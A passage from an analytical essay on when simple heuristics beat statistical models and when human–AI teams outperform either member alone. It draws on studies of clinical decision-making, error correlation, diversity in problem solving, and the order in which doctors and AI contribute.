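| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

The heuristic checks the cues in order of validity, stops at the first cue on which the two cities differ, and chooses the city with a 1 on that cue. A cue's validity is the share of past pairs it got right when the two cities differed on it. Rent control has the highest validity, 0.90, so the heuristic checks it first.

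Chicago and New Orleans both lack rent control, so the search moves on to vacant homes. Only Chicago has a 1 there, so take-the-best correctly picks it without using the other four cues. Los Angeles and New York match on the first five cues, so the choice depends on public housing, and it is again correct. For Chicago and New York, rent control gives the wrong answer, and no later cue can overturn it. Over all six pairs, take-the-best is right five times and uses two cues on average. Tallying, which counts the 1s, gets the same five right but uses all six cues every time.

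### Why estimating less can help

A standard result in statistics divides a method's expected squared error into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the method's average answer is from the true one, taken over the samples of data it might have learned from. Variance is how much its answer changes from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

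For example, suppose a new bakery sells 50 loaves a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The baker doesn't know the average and guesses 52 from experience. That guess has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its squared error is 4 however long the shop has been open. The average of n days' sales has no bias, but its variance is 100 ÷ n if the days are independent. The fixed guess therefore beats the average as long as n is below 25. Leaving out noise, the errors are:

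| Days of sales | Fixed guess | Average of past sales | Best mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 25 | 3.4 |
| 25 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

Take-the-best also keeps variance low by estimating less. It ranks each cue separately and ignores overlaps between them. A "greedy" version re-ranks the remaining cues after each step, using only the pairs that the earlier cues left undecided. This fits past data better, but each new ranking rests on fewer cases. When Gigerenzer and Brighton compared the two versions in artificial environments, variance explained almost all of the difference between them. The simple version did better in one environment and the greedy version in another.

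### How the heuristics did against statistics

In the best-known comparison, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best, tallying and multiple regression on 20 real problems, such as predicting house prices, professors' salaries and school dropout rates. They fitted each method to half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Regression, which gives every cue its own weight and allows for overlaps between cues, fitted the first half best. On the second half, take-the-best was the most accurate on average, followed by tallying and then regression. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two used 7.7. Experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

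Martignon and Laskey tested a Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another, on the same problems as the heuristic. The network took days of computing and was on average up to three percentage points more accurate than the heuristic.

The structure of a problem helps explain such results. If each cue has more weight than all the later ones combined, as with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the later cues can never outweigh the first one on which the options differ. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that in that case no weighted sum can beat take-the-best. Four of the 20 problems had this structure. When there are many cues of similar value, adding them up works better.

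Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, ran a larger comparison, with 63 data sets, and the heuristics did less well. After training on half of the objects in each set, the methods got these shares of new comparisons right:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision tree | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Single best cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

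Regression beat take-the-best by less than half a percentage point. Regression did worse in the older study, possibly because that study had reduced most measurements to "high" or "low", which discards detail that regression can use.

When the methods had only a few examples to learn from, tallying was generally the most accurate, because it has to learn only which way each cue points, which takes little evidence. Suppose a cue is right 80% of the time. Someone who has seen it in one comparison has an 80% chance of inferring its direction correctly, and so a 68% chance of deciding the next case correctly. After three comparisons, the chance of deciding the next case correctly rises to 74%.

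In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love accept that heuristics can beat ordinary regression but deny that ignoring information is the best policy. They proved that tallying and take-the-best behave like a learner whose prior beliefs are too strong for any evidence to change. For tallying, the belief is that all cues matter equally. Ordinary regression assumes no prior beliefs. When the researchers tested the range between these extremes on the 20 older data sets, a belief of intermediate strength predicted best in every one. They found the best strength by trying the whole range. A forecaster has to choose one in advance, but tests on past cases can guide the choice.

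They also showed that, in predicting which of two houses sold for more, take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100.

### When the past stops being a guide

More data help only if the future resembles the past. Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. Its engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries, but the model missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009 because it was trained on years in which flu came in winter. Google then increased the number of variables to about 160, and its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

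Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google's estimates from 2007 to 2015 with a rule that repeats the latest official weekly figure. This is the recency-weighted rule with all the weight on the newest result. The rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google's model. These errors are based on the final official figures, which came out later. With the figures first published, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google's model, and a regression on the same single figure did slightly better than the rule, at 0.24.

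Managers at an airline and a clothing firm used a similar rule, assuming that any customer who had bought nothing for nine months would not buy again. The rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing firm's, compared with 27% and 25% for a more complex statistical model. The two methods were equally accurate for an online CD shop. Investors can use a rule that needs no past data at all, dividing their money equally among the available funds. DeMiguel and colleagues compared this rule with 14 optimising methods that used ten years of data. It ranked first on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another.

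Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, replies that these rules succeed because they adapt quickly, not because they are simple. If the usual level of flu suddenly jumps, a rule that repeats the last figure is badly wrong only once, while a model tied to the old average stays wrong. But in an epidemic where cases double every week, the same rule always predicts half the true figure. Complex models can adapt too, and one won the M4 competition, a large forecasting contest. Castle adds that strict selection can prevent a model from fitting chance patterns. If a forecaster starts with 10,000 irrelevant variables and uses a test that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of passing, about one will remain.

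The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also expect complex methods to do better in stable conditions. They cite William Sherden's finding that economists' forecasts beat simple rules for government spending, which changes slowly, but did worse than the rules for interest rates, which are volatile.

These comparisons did not test heuristics against modern language models. Regression and Google's flu model had to learn almost everything from data on the task itself, so they were less accurate when those data were scarce or out of date. Language models can also use what they learned from other text, as in the Kickstarter forecasts. The argument from variance still applies to them, but a shortage of examples probably reduces their accuracy less.

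### Fixed formulas against experts

Another line of research compares simple formulas with human experts, and the experts rarely do better. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared statistical predictions with clinicians' informal judgement, and the statistical predictions were at least as accurate in every study. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface Meehl wrote in 1996, when there were 136 such studies and no more than 5% of them favoured the clinicians.

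Dawes drew the same conclusion about numerical predictions, such as forecasts of graduate students' grades, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. The formulas didn't need carefully fitted weights, because equal weights predicted almost as well and sometimes better. Weighting cues equally is tallying, so a heuristic that Gigerenzer and Brighton count among the mind's strengths is also a formula that outperforms experts.

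A formula has an advantage partly because it always gives the same answer to the same facts. Suppose an admissions tutor weighs grades and references just as a good formula does, except that mood and tiredness add random errors with half the standard deviation of the formula's scores. If the formula's scores correlate 0.60 with students' later results, the tutor's correlate only 0.54. The tutor's errors add to the variance term in the error equation. Simple heuristics help by reducing variance, so the same reasoning favors letting a machine apply them.

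### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case where a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts, with good reason, that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that the professor broke a leg this morning. The formula has no variable for broken legs, and past data would hardly help, because such accidents are too rare to show up in records of cinema visits.

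Broken-leg cases are compatible with Meehl's general finding. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) state the two as separate conditions that can both be true. A program may be better than doctors at both detecting a disease and ruling it out, while the doctors are still right about some of the patients it gets wrong.

People too often think they have found an exception to a formula. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a person knows a decisive fact in ten of the cases it gets wrong. Overruling it in those ten raises the score to 810. If the person also overrules it on a hunch in 100 other cases, 80 of which it had right, the score falls to 750. Overruling helps only where the formula is more likely to be wrong than right. When clinicians could overrule a formula, they tended to do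 worse than the formula alone.

### Heuristics without people

Computers applied take-the-best and tallying in all the comparisons above, so a heuristic's success does not show that a person is needed. *Simple trees in complex forests* (2016) describes a program that learns take-the-best from its component rules, and *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that relies on tallying and similar shortcuts. In a reply to Castle and other commentators, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) call this approach "psychological AI" and trace it to Simon.

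Perhaps people are still needed to choose the right heuristic. In an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto, participants used six cues to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. Take-the-best gave the right answer about 90% of the time for one group, and a weighted sum of all the cues did so for the other. With feedback, the first group's choices moved towards take-the-best and the second group's moved away from it. People can evidently learn which method suits an environment without anyone telling them.

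But a program can make the same choice by testing each method on past cases. It may not need a list of heuristics to choose from. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) uses language models to generate tasks like those people meet in real life, then trains models on these tasks. The trained models develop suitable strategies, so nobody has to design a heuristic for each task.

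Choosing a method by its past record stops working when conditions change. Levinthal points out that an algorithm's underlying logic stays fixed between rounds of training. A baker who sees a supermarket opening across the road knows that sales are about to fall before the sales figures show it. This is another broken-leg case, and it gives the baker a good reason to overrule the forecast. The baker loses this advantage once someone adds the information to the algorithm's inputs, if the algorithm can use it.

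## The case that joint gains come from making different mistakes

A baker who overrules a good sales forecast improves on it only on days when the forecast is wrong and the baker is right. The same reasoning applies to any pair of decision-makers. Applying it requires only a record of which cases each gets wrong, with no assumption about what people or machines are best at.

### Corrected errors and spoiled answers

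Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right, a person gets 800 right, and their errors are independent:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 720 | 180 |
| Machine wrong | 80 | 20 |

When the person and the machine agree, the team keeps their answer. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the team has to choose. The team outscores the machine alone only if it corrects more of the machine's errors than it adds by rejecting the machine's correct answers. The same condition applies to outscoring the person alone.

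Suppose the team sides with the person in 40 of the 80 cases that only the person gets right, and in 45 of the 180 that only the machine gets right. Compared with the machine's score of 900, the team gains 40 and loses 45, for a total of 895. That is 95 more than the person alone and 5 fewer than the machine alone, so the team achieves augmentation without synergy.

This team is fairly discerning, because it sides with the person half the time when the person is right and only a quarter of the time when the person is wrong. But the machine is right in 2.25 times as many of the disagreements as the person, so the team still spoils more correct answers than it corrects errors. With a machine that gets 990 right, the team can correct only 8 errors and can spoil 198 correct answers. To break even, it would have to be almost 25 times as likely to side with the person when the person is right as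 when the person is wrong. If it corrected half of the 8 errors, spoiling just 2% of the 198 correct answers would cancel the gain. This may partly explain why the average pair in Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments showed no synergy.

Shared errors leave the team less to gain and make it harder to break even. If the person shares 60 of the first machine's 100 errors instead of 20, the team can correct only 40 errors and can spoil 140 correct answers. To break even, it must be 3.5 times as likely to side with the person when the person is right as when the person is wrong. If they share no errors, the team can correct 100 errors and spoil 200 correct answers, so it need only be twice as likely.

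### Seven sets of clinical decisions

Campagner and colleagues formalize this counting as two conditions. Human correction holds if the machine is usually wrong when the person and machine disagree and the final answer is the person's. Algorithmic correction holds if the person is usually wrong when they disagree and the final answer is the machine's. If the team always keeps an answer that the person and machine agree on, it achieves synergy (beats each of them alone) exactly when both conditions hold. When the machine is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough, because a team that beats the machine also beats the person.

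The conditions are certain because they follow from the definition of synergy, but for the same reason they can't be used to predict it. Ferrario and colleagues point out that measuring synergy requires the true answers, which nobody has when making the decision.

Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions against data from seven clinical studies. In each one, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a machine's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns count the disagreements in which the clinician stuck to the original diagnosis:

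| Task | Clinician alone | Machine alone | Together | Machine errors corrected | Correct machine answers overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Bowel inflammation (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
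| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Synergy appeared in the last three studies. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, and they overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a much better machine makes people less willing to correct it. Their counts don't fit that explanation well, because clinicians kept their own view in 68% to 87% of disagreements in the four failures, compared with 47% to 73% in the three successes. They overrode the machine often enough, but did not distinguish well between cases where they were right and cases where they were wrong. With the knee scans, they kept their diagnosis in 91% of the disagreements where they were right and 84% of those where they were wrong.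 A simpler explanation is that when a machine is more accurate, people have fewer errors to correct and more chances to override a correct answer.

Sensible use of advice does not guarantee synergy, and synergy can occur without it. Campagner and colleagues define appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice more often than rejecting it, and rejecting wrong advice more often than accepting it. If the team in the 1,000-case example corrected 41 machine errors instead of 40, it would meet both conditions and still score only 896. In the colitis study, there was synergy even though clinicians who had been wrong rejected the machine's correct answer 345 times and accepted it only 174 times.

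Part of the gain in the colitis study may have had little to do with the machine. The final decisions included 70 more correct answers than the clinicians' first diagnoses. A net 37 of these came from cases where the clinician changed an answer that the machine had agreed with. Clinicians might have made some of those changes without any advice, just by looking at the same video again. Five of the seven studies used simulated machines, whose errors may not resemble those of real ones. The two studies with real systems, on X-rays and colorectal lesions, had the largest gains, though the X-ray study covered only 288 decisions.

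### How much people and machines overlap

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how far people and programs have difficulty with the same images. In the study, 145 people and five image-recognition programs sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. Some images that nearly all the programs misclassified were easy for people, and vice versa. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence of pairs of people, pairs of programs, and mixed pairs. With the true category held fixed, the model estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's and a program's underlying scores, compared with about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two programs.

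Their formula shows how much that difference is worth. Let s be the strength of a member's signal, meaning how far the score for the right category exceeds the scores for the wrong ones on average, relative to the noise in the scores. If two members have strengths s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of ρ, then

pair's strength² = (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

When two members are equally strong, their combined signal is 20% stronger than either member's alone if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.4, and 8% stronger if ρ is 0.7. The gain shrinks quickly when one member is weaker. A member half as strong as the other adds 12% to the stronger member's signal if their errors are independent, but less than 1% if ρ is 0.4.

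Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a mixed pair of one person and one program beats both a pair of people and a pair of programs. They found that it does so only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences. With the correlations they used to predict that range, the formula requires a weaker program to have at least 79% of the person's signal strength, or a weaker person to have at least 72% of the program's.

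Combining answers well also depends on knowing which one to trust in each case. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs got 63.6% right when the model combining their answers ignored confidence and each side's habitual errors. Using people's ratings of their own confidence as low, medium or high raised this to 68.6%. Adding the programs' confidence and a correction for habitual errors raised it to 74.8%.

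Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) found much the same with language models in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. Experts and three versions of Llama 2, an old model from Meta, had to tell the real summary of a neuroscience study from one with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but different questions were hard for the two groups. Adding an expert improved every team of models when a formula weighted each answer by confidence, but didn't reliably help when the formula ignored confidence. The researchers chose models and questions for which the difference in accuracy was small, because a far more accurate model might leave the person nothing to add.

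Both studies used a formula fitted to past cases to make the final choice. A doctor who disagrees with a program has to choose without such a formula, and usually without a record of how similar disagreements turned out.

### Why simple rules can't guarantee a gain

A natural rule is to give the person and the machine fixed weights. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show when this can't produce synergy. In one of their examples, a doctor and a program grade the severity of a disease in two equally common types of patient. The figures are average errors, in grades, and I have added a column for equal weights:

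| | Doctor | Program | Equal weights | 75% weight on the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A patients | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Type B patients | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| All patients | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

With fixed weights, the team's average error is the same weighted average of 0.75 and 0.50, so it can't be below 0.50. Synergy requires the weights to shift towards whoever is better at each type of case, and it requires that neither side be better at every type. The doctor and the program may both make larger errors on type A, as long as the difference between their errors varies enough from one type to the other.

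In this example, type B patients do worse than with the doctor alone, with an average error of 0.46 instead of 0.35. Donahue and colleagues prove that whenever there is synergy in their model, at least one type of patient does worse than with the doctor alone. They assume that the team's error for each type lies between the doctor's and the program's. If the team did better than the doctor for every type, the program would therefore do at least as well as the team for every type, and the team could not beat it.

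The result applies to averages of errors, not averages of estimates. If the true value is 100, and a person estimates 110 and a machine estimates 92, they are off by 10 and 8, but the average of their estimates, 101, is off by only 1. Fixed weights can therefore produce synergy in numerical estimates when the two sides tend to err in opposite directions or independently, a possibility that Donahue and colleagues' assumption rules out.

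Confidence seems to offer a better rule for yes-or-no questions, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that it guarantees nothing, even if both sides are calibrated. Calibrated means that, of all the cases to which someone gives a 70% chance, 70% turn out positive. A small example, built in the same way as their proof, has a doctor and a program estimating the chance that each of 34 patients is ill:

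| Patients | Doctor | Program | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 80% | ill |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | ill |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | ill |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | ill |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | healthy |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | healthy |

The doctor and the program are both calibrated. For instance, the doctor gives 15 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 12 of them are. Each alone classifies 29 patients correctly. Following whichever is more confident, or averaging their probabilities, gets only 28 right, because both rules call the last six patients ill.

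Peng and colleagues prove that every fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no has this weakness in some setting, unless it essentially always follows the same side. Such a rule can still follow the other side when that side is completely certain. For example, if the doctor decides unless the program gives 100%, the team gets 31 right. This resembles the broken-leg case, in which one side knows a decisive fact.

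Records of both sides' past judgments on the same patients offer another way out. With enough of them, anyone would notice that patients are healthy whenever one side gives 80% and the other 40%, and could then classify all 34 correctly. Independent errors can also make a combination reliable, as when many jurors vote separately, but nobody can assume that a person and a machine err independently. Campagner and colleagues overstate the theorem when they describe it as showing that synergy is generally impossible under such rules. The theorem rules out a guarantee across all possible settings, and a rule that fails in one hospital may work well in another.

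Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a threshold of error correlation above which no rule based on answers and confidence can produce synergy. When the human and the AI have the same accuracy a, their formula reduces to a² ÷ (1 − a). At an accuracy of 0.8, the formula gives a threshold of 3.2, but their text gives 0.8. Because no correlation can exceed 1, the formula doesn't rule out synergy at any correlation once accuracy is above about 0.62. A footnote limits the formula to accuracies near chance. In the model of Steyvers and colleagues, two equally strong members gain something at any correlation below 1.

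Their data are more useful than the formula. Among 4,000 pairs of people and programs classifying Steyvers and colleagues' images, those with error correlations below the estimated threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while those above it gained a statistically insignificant 0.3. This supports the claim that pairs with less correlated errors gain more. The result applies only to combining finished answers, because a discussion between the two sides could produce an answer that neither had at the start.

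Some impossibility results depend on an unusually strict benchmark. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a team that always adopts one side's answer can never achieve complementarity, but the proof compares the team with an imaginary judge who picks the better answer in every case. In the 1,000-case example, that judge scores 980, so a team that scored 950 would fail Ferrario's test even though it beat the machine by 50 cases.

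### Searchers who get stuck in different places

The same idea applies to search methods. When one searcher is stuck, as on the landscape with the false summit, a partner who searches differently may find an improvement.

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made a stronger claim, which became known as "diversity trumps ability". In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value. A searcher has three different step lengths between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. It tries them in turn, moves whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of the three helps. A group of ten searchers chosen at random from the 6,840 possible ones did better than a group of the ten with the best individual results.

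Hong and Page also proved that, under three assumptions, a large enough group drawn at random from a pool of searchers almost certainly outperforms an equally large group of the best individual performers. The assumptions are that every searcher sometimes stops short of the best solution, that at least one searcher can improve on any solution short of the best, and that one searcher is the best on average.

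Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the theorem's conclusion adds little to its assumptions. If a pool has six kinds of searcher, fifty drawn at random almost certainly include all six, which together always find the best solution. The best fifty out of 10,000 draws are almost certainly copies of the same searcher, and they get stuck wherever one copy would. The theorem therefore compares a group containing every kind of searcher with a group of identical searchers, which is of very little use to an employer deciding whom to hire. Thompson also showed that the theorem as stated is false unless every solution has a different value.

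The simulation does not depend on clones. Thompson reproduced its result but attributed it to randomness rather than diversity, because groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's diversity measure did worse than the typical random group. That measure compares step lengths position by position, so it treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, even though both searchers use the same steps. A group of ten can therefore get the maximum score with only ten different steps among its members.

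The number of different steps in each group explains the result better. In one of Thompson's runs, the ten best searchers had ten different steps between them, while a sample random group had 19, so the random group did have more of the variety that matters for this task. A group gets stuck only at a point that is better than every point its members can reach in one step. When values are random, that is true of about 1 point in 11 for the best searchers and 1 in 20 for the random group. The best searchers can therefore get stuck at about 182 points, and the random group at about 100.

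It is less clear whether this carries over to real problems. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, diverse groups explore more widely and are less likely to get stuck in the same place, but random groups are reliably more diverse than groups of experts only under certain conditions, including a sufficiently rugged landscape and a large number of available search methods. If the landscape's values are purely random, a good result at one point gives no information about nearby points, so there is little for an expert to know. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

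Evidence from people is mixed too. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which diversity beat ability when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem. This may be because overestimates and underestimates of marbles cancel out, while most people may make the same mistake on a statistical problem.

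For a person and a machine working together, the main lesson of Hong and Page's model is that a partner can't spoil a good solution if every proposed change can be checked. The model's searchers see the value of each candidate and never accept a worse one. Similarly, when a program has thorough tests or a proof has a reliable checker, a much weaker partner with different methods can help, and failed attempts only waste time. That partner could just as well be a second machine that searches differently. A diagnosis usually can't be checked this way, so a partner who can correct errors can also spoil correct answers.

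## Evidence on who should search first

Whoever searches first determines what the second searcher has to work with. Sen and Jakkaraju would have a skilled person search first, while common practice is to start with the machine. Their simulation doesn't settle which order is better, because its evidence for putting the person first comes only from runs in which the person did well. The disagreement comes down to a trade-off between the quality and variety of candidates. An expert who narrows the field before a machine searches it should make the average candidate better, but the candidates will also be more alike, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them.

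### When narrowing the field pays

On an unrestricted list, the best-looking of n candidates has an expected value of r times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, where r is the chooser's accuracy. Suppose narrowing raises the candidates' average value by d and shrinks their spread to a fraction s of what it was. If r stays the same, the best-looking candidate is now worth d plus s times the old figure. Narrowing therefore wins if

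d > r × (expected maximum of n draws) × (1 − s)

With r at 0.6, a hundred candidates and s at 0.5, d must exceed about 0.75. For example, an art director who tells a program to design only book covers with large lettering might halve the variety of the designs. The average design then has to improve by three-quarters of a standard deviation to make up for it. With r still at 0.6, d must exceed these amounts:

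| Candidates | Spread falls by a tenth | Spread falls by half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.97 |

When machine search takes fewer resources, the list of options gets longer, so narrowing it must bring a larger benefit to be worthwhile. The same is true when the chooser has better judgment, because a good judge gains more from variety.

Holding r fixed makes narrowing look better than it is, because similar candidates are harder to tell apart. If the chooser's errors stay the same size while the spread halves, r falls from 0.6 to 0.35, and d must exceed about 1.06 instead of 0.75.

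Whether an expert can clear the bar depends on how the expert narrows the field. Suppose the art director only rules out the half that looks worse, using judgement that correlates 0.6 with true value. The average rises by 0.48 and the spread falls by just 12%. With a hundred candidates, that rise is well above the bar of 0.18, so narrowing helps if somebody else, with independent errors, makes the final choice. If the art director also makes the final choice and judges the same way both times, narrowing helps only about as much as doubling the list, because the art director would have rejected the worse half at the end anyway. Going from 100 candidates to 200 adds 0.14, and a machine can supply the extra hundred at almost no cost.

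The case for having an expert search first is strongest when the expert knows something that nobody can apply later, or when each candidate takes a lot of time or money to produce.

### Three effects that are easy to confuse

When an expert searches first and the result is good, the cause may be the order, the expert's knowledge, or anchoring. Anchoring is the tendency for later judgements to stay close to the first answer seen, whether or not that answer is right.

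Testing the effect of order requires people of the same ability to work with the same machine in both orders. Testing the effect of expertise requires comparing experts with novices in the same order, and testing anchoring requires comparing right and wrong first answers in the same order. Few studies vary one of these factors while holding the other two constant. The experiments on order also did not measure d or s, so they provide only indirect evidence about the narrowing condition.

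### Doctors who see the machine's answer before or after their own

The most direct test of who should go first comes from medicine. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American doctors, in small groups, to one of two procedures. Some doctors saw an analysis of each case by a version of GPT-4 with special instructions before answering. The others answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answer. The doctors had an hour for up to six written cases, and graders scored the answers without knowing which procedure the doctor had followed.

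| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The trial had enough cases to detect a difference of 10 points, and its results are compatible with anything from a doctor-first lead of about 2 points to an AI-first lead of nearly 8. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. That difference was significant, but it was a secondary result, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points.

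The doctor made the final decision in both groups, so neither group matches the human-first order in Sen and Jakkaraju's model. In the trial's "AI as a second opinion" group, the doctor went first, then the AI, then the doctor again.

In the trial, the AI also anchored on the doctors' answers, so the doctor-first group got a less independent second opinion. Doctors in this group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it apparently did not. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. Everett and colleagues calculated the second figure by comparing the AI's lists with the diagnoses of doctors in the other group.

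A hospital could avoid this by giving the AI only the case and withholding the doctor's notes until it had answered. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from the AI seeing those notes, and some from other details of the software. For example, a table comparing the two analyses appeared automatically in the doctor-first group, unless the AI omitted it, while doctors in the other group had to request it. Six doctors in the doctor-first group also did not follow the procedure.

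Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, found the opposite order better. Physicians made diagnoses while thinking aloud, and received AI advice either with the clinical information, after an initial diagnosis, or not at all. Those who received it after an initial diagnosis did best, and those who received none did worst. Physicians who diagnosed before seeing the advice worked through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

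The two results can both be right, because being drawn to a machine's answer is harmful only if the answer is wrong. Suppose doctors and a machine disagree about some yes-or-no questions. Doctors who see the machine's answer first adopt it 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Doctors who commit to their own answer first adopt the machine's 75% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. The second group is more discerning, but the first group gets more answers right if the machine is right in more than two-thirds of the disagreements. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI scored 12 points higher than unaided doctors, so deferring to it was usually right. As machines improve, committing first should matter less for accuracy, although it may still help doctors notice when the machine is wrong.

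Neither trial isolates the effect of a wrong first answer, but one described in NEJM Clinician does. The researchers gave 44 physicians six fictitious cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT. They randomly assigned the physicians to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors deliberately added. About 70% consulted it, and those exposed to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so such training does not eliminate the effect. The trial varied only whether the advice was right, so it cannot show whether forming a view first would have protected them.

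A model's tendency to adopt people's answers can help if those answers are right. *Human-AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* examines influence in both directions across 35 cases. Clinicians did better after consulting a strong model's list of possible diagnoses, and pooled lists from several clinicians were a particularly effective input for the models. Pooling probably helps because one doctor's mistake carries less weight in a combined list.

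*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) tested whether order affects what people learn. In this larger trial, 552 American adults practised checking health claims. One group saw an AI's answer first, another saw the evidence first, and a third practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged sixteen new claims without an AI's answer. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and the estimate slightly favoured the answer-first group. The groups also differed in whether people committed to an answer, could revise it and received feedback, so the trial did not isolate the effect of order. The AI's answers during practice were always correct, so participants never had to learn to reject a wrong one.

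Timing can also matter simply because teams have longer to use information they receive early. In the experiment in *It Depends on the Timing*, teams developed a new product, and each member had only part of the information needed. A chatbot gave the team critical information in either the first or the second half of the discussion, and teams that received it in the first half made better decisions. The extra time is a good reason to hear early from a person or program that has new information.

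### Who hands over and who decides

Going first can also mean deciding who does which part of the work. A person may choose which questions to pass to a machine, or the machine may choose which to pass to a person. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) cites research by Fügener and colleagues for the point that people may misjudge their own ability relative to AI, which matters a great deal when people delegate.

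Suppose a machine can answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. It passes the 100 questions on which its confidence is lowest to a person, who gets 75 right where the machine would have got 50, so the total rises to 925. If the person delegates instead and keeps 300 questions that look easy, the person might get 255 right where the machine would have got 280, and the total would fall to 875. Even a competent person can lower the score by overestimating their ability relative to the machine's.

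For an AI to delegate well, its confidence must reflect how likely it is to be right. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* treats this as a statistical problem. An AI workflow answers first, and a rule then determines which answers to release and which to send to human experts. The aim is to release as many answers as possible while controlling the error rate among them. Experts evaluate some of the answers to set the rule, and the number of evaluations needed depends on how good the AI is.

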